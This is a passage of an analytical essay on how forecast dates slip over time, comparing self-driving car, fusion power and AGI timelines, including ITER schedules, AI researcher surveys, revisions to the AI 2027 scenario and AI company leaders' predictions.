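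Forecasts about the industry have not become much more reliable with its success, either. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that the company's weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026. The actual figure in February 2026 was just over 400,000.

### Why the last part took so long

Ordinary driving is fairly easy to automate, but rare situations are not. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event, such as a mattress falling off a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each happens once in ten million miles. A car will then meet one every 1,000 miles on average. Teaching the car to handle one kind removes only a ten-thousandth of the problem.

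Self-driving cars also need to be far more reliable than a demonstration can show. In 2016 Musk promised a drive of about 2,800 miles from Los Angeles to New York without a single touch of the controls. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have one injury crash in about 265,000 miles and one serious crash in about 4.8 million. A perfect trip across the country would have covered about 1% of the average distance between injury crashes. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have serious crashes less often than human drivers do, a company would need about 14 million miles without one.

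This helps explain how people who knew the technology could sincerely give dates that were much too early. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and engineers double that distance every year, after six years it will go 6,400 miles between mistakes and can usually cross the country without one. It will seem finished to a passenger, but at the same pace it will need over five more years to match a person's 265,000 miles. Musk knew about this problem in 2017, when he explained that a car that crashed once in a thousand trips would not be good enough to sleep in. In the same answer, he predicted that drivers would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years.

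Waymo made the problem easier by letting its cars request help from remote staff. Hubbard reports that staff assisted cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. With this help, the service can work even if the cars are much less reliable at finishing a trip alone than at avoiding a crash, as long as they can detect when they are stuck and wait safely.

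The delays in self-driving cars are a poor guide to when AI will become useful for work such as writing software or drafting translations. A program that does this work can be useful despite frequent errors if people or automatic tests catch them easily. Developers can also run millions of software tests in parallel, while a car company has to wait for rare events on real roads. The delays are more relevant to forecasts that AI will do a whole job unsupervised where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to reverse, such as giving anaesthetics or running a power grid. A forecaster who extrapolates from impressive demonstrations in those jobs needs to say how often the system fails, how rarely it would have to fail, and how quickly the gap is closing.

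## Fusion power and the test of a receding date

Critics of AI forecasts often compare AI with fusion power, which, according to an old joke, is always thirty years away. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does, and a power station would have to do this reliably while producing far more energy than it used. The joke implies that fusion has a slip rate of 1, meaning that the predicted date moves one year later for every year that passes. Anyone with a set of dated forecasts can check whether this is true of fusion or AI.

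### Dates for fusion power since 1955

In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades", as the Indian think tank Gateway House quotes him. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists thought this was highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted he was being conservative.

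According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, someone at the next conference asked Bhabha how much longer the work would take, and he answered "Twenty minus two". That conference met in 1958, so the story may be off by a year. Either way, a forecaster who counts down to a fixed date has a slip rate of about zero, and the forecast can be checked when the date arrives. Bhabha died in 1966, before his date arrived, so he never had to explain why the forecast was wrong.

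The 1968 forecast below comes from Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. The 1990 dates come from FPAC (1990), a committee that advised the US Department of Energy. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) lists the last two forecasts.

| When | Who | What | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | Useful electricity from fusion | 1975 | Unmet |
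| 1968 | David Rose, fusion scientist | Fusion power enters the grid | 1993 to 2003 | Unmet |
| 1976 | US government planners | A demonstration reactor | 1998, with enough money | Unmet, and the money did not come |
| 1990 | FPAC | A demonstration plant, then a commercial one | 2025, then 2040 | First date unmet, second open |
| 2012 | European fusion laboratories | Fusion electricity | 2050 | Open |
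| 2021 | US National Academies | A pilot plant | 2040 | Open |

Between 1976 and 1990, the American date for a demonstration plant moved from 1998 to 2025. It slipped 27 years in 14, a slip rate of 1.9. In Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*, a physicist with 60 years in the field describes a similar rate. When the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was said to be 10 years away, and after 20 years it was said to be 20 years away. That is a slip rate of 2, and a forecaster who knows little except how long people have been trying can be consistent while slipping at that rate. The physicist adds that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

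### The 1976 plan and the missing money

ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) gave different dates for different budgets. ERDA, the US agency then responsible for energy research, described five budget options and left the choice to politicians.

| Option | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | Open-ended |
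| II | Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum useful effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to a point, going faster would have been cheaper, because the government would have paid for fewer years of research.

In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration fusion plant around the end of the century. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, Dean (2004) recalls that the government never carried out the plan, as the energy crisis was ending and the Reagan administration took office the following January. Dean had chaired the planning group in 1976, so he had a reason to blame the budget.

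The spending records support him. According to the figures in *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, the government spent about $4.6 billion on magnetic fusion from 1978 to 1998, in 1978 dollars. That is 30% of the cost of option III and 42% of what the cheaper option II required over the same years. Spending was above option II in 1978 and 1979 but fell below it in 1980 and never caught up. The planners had forecast that a programme without growing budgets might never build a power station.

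The unmet-conditions defence is unusually strong here because the planners stated the condition in advance, gave a date for each version of it, and left budgets that anyone can compare with the records. However, the defence shows only that the 1998 date was never fairly tested, and $15.5 billion might still not have been enough.

Better-funded fusion projects suggest that more money might not have kept fusion on schedule. The American programme to ignite fuel pellets with lasers got much of its money from the military and, by Dean's account, was funded considerably better than magnetic fusion. In 2004 Dean wrote that the programme aimed to achieve ignition around 2010 at its main machine, the National Ignition Facility in California. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, about twelve years late.

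The defence also weakens each time forecasters reuse it. FPAC's 2025 date assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, but Congress provided $244 million. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that a presidential panel warned in 1995 of a "strong probability" that the next set of planned budgets would not arrive either. Conn (1999) argues in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that outside events, often global ones, caused all the major upturns and downturns in fusion research, and that scientific success alone had never produced a lasting increase in support.

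By the 1990s, fusion forecasters had good reason to doubt that the money would come, and they should have accounted for that doubt in their dates. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of being funded by Congress, a 70% chance of producing a plant on time if it is funded, and almost no chance otherwise. The overall chance of a plant by that date is then about 14%. A committee that publishes only the date leaves readers to assume the chance is much nearer 70%.

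The American programme eventually stopped giving a date. After cutting the budget for 1996, Congress told the Department of Energy to concentrate on the underlying science instead of a development schedule, and the department's advisers described a new programme with no target date for a demonstration plant. Without a date, the programme could not miss another deadline, but Dean regretted the change because he wanted a serious effort to produce electricity.

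### ITER's successive schedules

ITER is an experimental reactor that the European Union and six countries are building in southern France. Its main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. It will not generate electricity, so its dates are for an experimental step toward a power station. To reach its main goal, it must burn deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen.

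The dates below come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, ITER's announcements in 2010 and 2016, and ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024).

| Schedule | First operation | Full electric current in the plasma | Deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2010 | 2018 | Not compared | 2026 |
| July 2010 | 2019 | Not compared | 2027 |
| November 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
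| July 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

From July 2010 to July 2024, the planned date of first operation slipped 15 years, or about 1.1 years per year, and the planned date for operation with deuterium and tritium slipped 12 years, or about 0.9 years per year.

The 2024 revision also changed the first milestone. The operation planned for 2025 was a brief test with hydrogen, at less than 1% of the full current and with important parts missing. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called it "rather symbolic", according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The operation planned for 2034 uses a much more complete machine and begins 27 months of research. Comparing 2025 with 2034 therefore exaggerates the delay. The full-current milestone kept its meaning, and its date slipped only three years between the last two schedules, a rate of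 0.4. ITER announced the change openly and made the first milestone harder, but did so after it knew it would miss the old one.

ITER blamed the delay on the Covid-19 pandemic, the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before, poor quality control, and planning that was "too optimistic". The pandemic cannot explain the earlier delays, because the planned start of operation had already moved from 2016 to 2025 before the pandemic began. But ITER's admission that its planning was too optimistic gives outsiders a reason to trust its next schedule a little more.

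So far ITER is keeping to that schedule. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), workers had installed six of the nine large sections of the reactor chamber by July 2026, the sixth almost six months early. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reports that they installed the seventh in November and plan to finish by the second quarter of 2027. Most of the risk, though, lies in making the finished machine work.

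### Ignition and the private companies

In the December 2022 experiment at the National Ignition Facility, lasers delivered about 2 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released about 3 megajoules. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the facility was far from producing net energy. By May 2026 it had achieved ignition at least ten times, its researcher Tammy Ma said in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*. Arianna Gleason, a physicist at another American laboratory, told Gizmodo that the lasers fire one to three times a day and that a power station would need about ten shots a second. That is almost 300,000 times the rate of three shots a day.

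Private companies have given earlier dates than governments. In 2023 the American company Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. In 2021 another company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, planned to start its test reactor in 2025, but by early 2026 it expected to start it in 2027, a slip rate of about 0.4. According to Ma, no other facility had come close to her facility's energy gain by May 2026. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, expected that within a few years some magnetic machines would produce more energy than goes into their fuel, and that within ten years a machine would cover all its own energy losses.

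Helion would have to move much faster than that to meet its date. Its promise is at least easy to check, because the company has named a customer, a product and a year. Romero Talamás also repeated the old defence that government funding "was never enough". Private investors are now the largest fusion funders in Western countries, so companies that miss their dates will find it harder to blame governments.

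### Is fusion always thirty years away?

Takeda and colleagues collected statements about when fusion power would arrive from 45 publications between 1985 and 2022 and fitted curves to them. Their curve for a first demonstration plant gives these predicted waits.

| Year of forecast | Wait | Implied date | Slip rate over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 | |
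| About 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 | 1.9 |
| About 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 | 0.95 |
| About 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 | 0 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is technically wrong, but their figures support this only for the last decade, when the expected date stayed at about 2040. Over the full thirty years, the date moved back by 28.5 years, a slip rate of 0.95, which is very close to the joke's rate of 1. Their straight-line fits give slip rates of 0.75 for a demonstration plant and 0.57 for a commercial one, but neither is statistically distinguishable from 1.

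About a dozen of the 45 publications were repeating the joke that fusion is always some number of years away, and one was a book that set out to refute it. Takeda and colleagues counted these as forecasts because they reasoned that people who quote a number probably share the sentiment. But the number in the joke fell from 50 years in publications from 1996 to 2011, to 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018, so some of the apparent progress towards commercial fusion is a change in the joke. Takeda co-founded a fusion company and so has an interest in the conclusion, although he published every quotation for others to check.

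### Twenty years to AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for a similar pattern in forecasts of human-level AI. They used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Forecasters most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, and 34 of the 95 predictions fell between 16 and 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

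Forecasters may favor dates about twenty years away because these are close enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence that experts prefer such dates weak. Many forecasters giving an answer of twenty years also doesn't prove that the date recedes, since they could all have written in the same year. The date recedes if people who forecast later still predicted the same wait.

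AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* makes that test possible. It contains 65 predictions, after the group removed duplicates, survey averages and predictions about other things, and added some that were missing. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait was only 0.13, which suggests a slip rate of about 1, as in the fusion joke. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a slow change would have been hard to detect. The clearest exception is the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, a result with a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance.

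#### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which became a popular reason to ignore AI researchers' dates.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the paper's public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Another column showed how each person had reached a prediction, and 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper. The label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation, was therefore counted as an expert, while the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was not. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

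Armstrong then compared people by occupation, and the groups did differ, though some were very small. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

Both authors acknowledged the error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala said he was embarrassed by the mistake but proud that they had shared the data that exposed it. He also listed the evidence, independent of the faulty column, that experts predict AI badly: their dates disagree widely, many have failed, and psychologists find that people rarely become good at a task without feedback. He was right to keep that conclusion, but the correction removes any reason to think that expertise makes no difference to the dates people give.

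#### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Another popular claim is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. She reportedly compared the year people expected to be able to copy their minds into computers with the year each would turn seventy, and found that the dates matched. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that nobody kept her data.

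If the law held for AI, older people would predict much shorter waits. A 30-year-old who expected to live to 80 would say fifty years, and a 70-year-old would say ten. In AI Impacts' data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is -0.017, practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala, using a different method, found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The law may still hold for mind copying, which would save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would. People may also prefer dates within their lifetimes without choosing dates near the end of them. But the evidence gives no reason to dismiss someone's AI date because of their age.

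### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are a better test than collected statements because many researchers answer similar questions at the same time. Donald Michie's 1972 survey implies a median date of about 2014. AI Impacts and its collaborators later asked researchers in three large surveys when machines would outperform people at every task.

| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Slip rate since the previous survey |
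|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About 2014 | |
| 2016 | 2061 | 1.1 |
| 2022 | 2060 | -0.2 |
| 2023 | 2047 | -13 |

From 1972 to 2016, the predicted date moved back by slightly more than a year per year, much as fusion's did. From 2016 to 2023, it moved 14 years earlier, a slip rate of -2. The comparison with 1972 is only rough, because Michie asked a different question.

Almost all the recent movement happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT. A single year rarely justifies a change of 13 years, so researchers may have been slow to notice earlier progress or may have overreacted to one product. Their predicted date for automating every occupation was also unstable, moving from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The latest change was clearly toward earlier dates, but its size is uncertain.

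### How far the comparison with fusion goes

AI dates often depend on resources, as fusion dates do. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, for instance, now assume that development will go as fast as is technically feasible, which resembles option V of ERDA's 1976 plan. That plan also gave dates for smaller budgets. AI forecasters could likewise publish the date they would expect if investment fell by half. If investment did fall and a forecaster blamed it for a missed date, readers could check that explanation against the published alternative.

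In both fusion and AI, many people who predict dates need money or attention. AI Impacts compared public predictions about AI with older surveys of similar people and found that the survey answers tended to be about a decade later. It suspects that people with surprising views are more eager to announce them. The categories were rough and the groups small, but the gap is a reason to trust surveys over a list of public statements.

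The comparison between fusion and AI is weakest on funding. The US government spent $12.9 billion on magnetic fusion from 1953 to 2000, in 1992 dollars. Several technology companies now each spend more than that on data centres every year, even after adjusting for inflation. AI forecasters whose dates pass while spending is this high can't plausibly blame a lack of funding.

AI companies can also sell systems that fall short of AGI. A fusion plant that produces 90% of the electricity it consumes has none to sell, while an AI system that can do part of a job may be worth paying for. The income helps fund the next system, so AI research depends less on politicians' willingness to keep funding it. This makes a long pause less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the products will lead to AGI.

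Fusion and AI differ less in measurable progress than people often suppose. The 1995 presidential panel noted that the fusion power produced in experiments had increased about 100-million-fold in twenty years, but no power station followed. A steep rise in a measure is good evidence about a date only if the forecaster knows what level is enough and what else has to work. AI test scores can mislead in the same way, although some tests consist of tasks people already pay for.

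Slip rates can change too quickly for past rates to show whether the next date will hold. Someone who extended the 1972 to 2016 trend would have expected AI researchers in 2023 to predict a date of about 2069, but they predicted 2047. Fusion's slip rate also fell, from 1.9 in the 1990s to zero after 2012. A long record of receding dates is a good reason to doubt the next one, but new evidence about the technology can outweigh that record.

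## AGI dates of the 2020s

Some AI forecasters have moved their dates by years within months, first later and then earlier again, whereas fusion forecasts took decades to move by decades. The fullest record of these changes comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with three others. The heads of AI companies have given shorter forecasts with fewer qualifications, and the dates for several of these have passed.

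### What *AI 2027* predicted

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI systems speed up its research on algorithms by 50%, so a week with AI achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. In January 2027 a newer system triples the speed. Over the rest of that year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all people at all tasks.

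*AI 2027* warned that its forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than afterward, because AI would then start to affect the speed of its own development. It estimated that the events it described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, those events would take until the end of 2031.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028, and 2027 was the modal year. Readers could easily miss the difference because the text called the pace of events in 2027 "roughly our median guess", which sounds like a median date, and the team added its note about modes and medians more than seven months after publication.

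AI Futures Project lists both men's median dates for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group reported only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
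| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 (since late 2022) | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The earliest entries are partly guesswork. In early 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, from which Lifland later estimated a median of about 2050. The November 2020 entry comes from a remark about a "point of no return", which could arrive before AGI, so some of the apparent 20-year jump within 2020 may be due to a change of milestone.

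In notes on his own forecast changes, Lifland says he discounted early dates in 2021 because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. He moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he thinks this was at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He may have been learning from well-informed colleagues or just going along with them, but he can no longer say which because he has forgotten his exact reasons for that change and the one before it.

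Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had a slip rate of about 3 and Lifland's of nearly 5. Nine months without AGI can explain only a little of that. Lifland attributes his changes to corrections to the team's model, evidence of "downlift" (AI tools slowing people's work down), and early results from a new model. These are ordinary reasons to change a forecast, although correcting the model also means admitting that it had errors.

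### How newspapers reported the January revision

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", with autonomous coding now expected in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. Its headline is nearly the same as that of a story in *The Guardian* that the forecasters objected to.

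The story did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected later dates. But like the other articles, it compared that guess with a new median. It also seems to have mixed up the forecasters. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029 at the time, while Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project explained that its website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and that journalists had mistaken these for Kokotajlo's.

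The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new modal year prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first. Its correction was justified, but the newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, by more than two years in nine months for both forecasters.

### Grading the scenario against reality

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025. For each one, they estimated how fast events had moved compared with the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results, which gave an overall pace of 58% to 66%, depending on the method.

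The scenario, published in April 2025, put full coding automation about 21 months later and superintelligence about a year after that. At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months become 32. If that pace never changes, the implied dates are as follows.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
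| 90% | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they did not expect a constant pace. Their adjusted dates ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Grading a detailed scenario this way is much better than arguing about whether it "feels" on track. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

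The overall percentage is less reliable. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the pace was 75%, and the median prediction was 84%. They considered this a worse indicator, but the choice of method changes the predicted date of superintelligence by about a year.

An error in one of the team's graphs causes a similar problem. The nonprofit METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete at a given success rate. Progress on this measure ran at 104% of the pace that the team's 2025 model implied, but only 66% of the pace shown in their published graph. A strict judge would use the published graph, because that is what readers saw.

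The most serious objection is about which measures matter. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and Second Thoughts, a blog critical of the scenario, pointed out that the forecasters themselves estimated this speed-up at only 17% of the predicted level. Test scores and data centre construction contributed much more to the 65%. A co-author of the scenario replied that the AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is relevant because customers pay for useful work, but it also depends on prices and marketing, and it does not measure research speed.

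The low figure for research speed-up came partly from a change of opinion. Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of the year was close to what they had once assumed for the beginning. Grading forecasters by their own revised estimates is unreliable, even when the forecasters are honest.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, a more generous assessment by an outside reader, found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and called this a delay of weeks. But taking six months to make five months of predicted progress is a pace of about 83%, which would delay the predicted date of superintelligence by roughly half a year if it continued. The assessment also noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

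By August 2026 the forecasters had raised their estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may have come about because the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the test-score predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result was poor. Removing expired predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but a grade for the whole scenario should include them. The forecasters also acknowledged some clear misses. Chinese leaders had apparently not merged the country's AI projects, as they do in the scenario's chapter on mid-2026, and the chosen measure of public attention to AI had not moved.

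### Back to 2027

Soon after the newspaper coverage, the forecasters began moving their dates earlier. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements, and the newest models were continuing the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

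He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the requirement by three saves about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so about a third of his 18-month change may come from his impression of one model. He did not redefine the milestone, but that impression is much softer evidence than the measurements.

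In August the forecasters added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had estimated the inputs to all three himself, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

Less than three months later, the model proved to have badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it about five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had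 given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They could not settle on an explanation for their model's failure.

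The evidence for such a large change is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the gain, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3 instead of 1.7, which should have surprised the forecasters much less. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

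Oddly, the scenario's worst measure in February had become its best by November. AI's effect on research may have jumped, since METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. The forecasters' earlier estimate may also have been too low, or METR's may be too high. Lifland and colleagues also ran several simple extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these relied on Anthropic's figures or on workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, so they are not independent confirmation.

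Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspects that many people who revised their dates in November were making up for earlier failures to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing similar acceleration. He also worries that some are now overreacting. Both could be true of different people, and Kokotajlo's record is consistent with either. In under two years, he delayed his predicted dates by about three years and then reversed most of that delay. He may have overreacted to slow progress in 2025, or the evidence may have pointed in different directions at different times.

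#### The missing slowdown

Before August, only some of the forecasts assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development, but since then all of them have. The older and newer medians are therefore not strictly comparable, and some of the movement towards earlier dates could come from the change in assumptions.

The assumption matters more now because the forecasters are campaigning for changes that would make it false. In the same November post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Smaller slowdowns have already happened. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training work after a security incident this year. Judges will need to know in advance whether a pause of that size would excuse a missed forecast.

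Like the fusion planners who assumed full funding, the forecasters should also publish how likely they think their assumption is to hold.

If 2027 ends with no slowdown and no superhuman researcher, the November 2026 forecast will deserve more criticism than the original scenario, because it called the arrival of such a researcher likely with only about a year to go. If one does arrive by then, the April 2025 scenario will deserve credit for its modal year, and the late 2025 revisions will look like a step in the wrong direction.

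### What company leaders promised

Company leaders rarely publish probability distributions or keep lists of their past forecasts. Their best-known recent forecasts are short remarks, hedged with words such as "probably" and "may" that headlines tend to omit.

| Who | When | What | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | April 2024 | AI is smarter than the smartest human | "Probably next year, within two years" | Missed, in Gary Marcus's judgement |
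| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | 2025 | Partly met |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic, he said, but not generally |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Unmet for code in general |
| Sam Altman | June 2025 | AI systems can probably work out novel insights | 2026 | Met |
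| Elon Musk | January 2026 | AI may be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |

Musk's best guess for when AI will be smarter than every human moved one year later between April 2024 and January 2026, a slip of about 0.6 years per year elapsed. He has never said how anyone would test this. In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, but AI agents still fail at many research tasks that take a person a few hours. A supporter could cite the mathematical results and a critic could cite the failures without either of them misreading him.

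Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", without limiting the forecast to his own company. In October 2025, after the six months had passed, he said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. This narrowed the forecast in his favor. Google, which builds its own AI models, put its share at only about half in early 2026.

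The share of code is also a poor measure of how much AI helps. If AI writes 900 lines and a programmer writes 100, AI has written 90% of the code, but its share falls to 75% if the programmer then deletes 600 of the AI's lines. Even when AI does write 90% of the code, the work may not go much faster, because the remaining 10% may take most of the time. METR thinks AI was probably not the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, when Amodei was saying that AI wrote 90% of the company's code.

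Altman's forecast for 2025 is hard to grade because "materially change" has no threshold. Coding agents became a real business that year, but, as Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted, agents that book trips or order food attracted few users. His forecast for 2026 was bolder and came true, most clearly when AI solved a major mathematical problem in September. He has been less exact about AGI itself. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and seven months later he said "AGI" was not a very useful term.

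Anthropic's date for "powerful AI" is due soon. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected AI with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%, under a stricter definition meant to make the forecast testable. Redwood's forecaster gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but wished it had also made intermediate predictions. He later admitted in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had badly underestimated AI on programming tasks that are easy to check. His 6% estimate is therefore less reliable, but the error isn't enough to make Anthropic's date likely.

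### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman set two goals for OpenAI. He called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also warned that OpenAI might "totally fail" at the second goal. Both were targets for the company's own work, and he stated them more modestly than most executives state their dates.

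On 6 September 2026 the company declared the first goal met. The wording had changed along the way.

| When | Description of the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Intern-level AI research assistant" |
| March 2026 | "Autonomous" intern that handles tasks of a few days |
| September 2026 | Carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that take a skilled researcher a few days |

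The March description comes from Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), and the September one from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The length of the tasks stayed the same, but "well-defined" and "under human direction" replaced "autonomous". This change made the goal easier to meet, and OpenAI published the September definition at the same time as the result, though it can fairly reply that interns normally work under direction.

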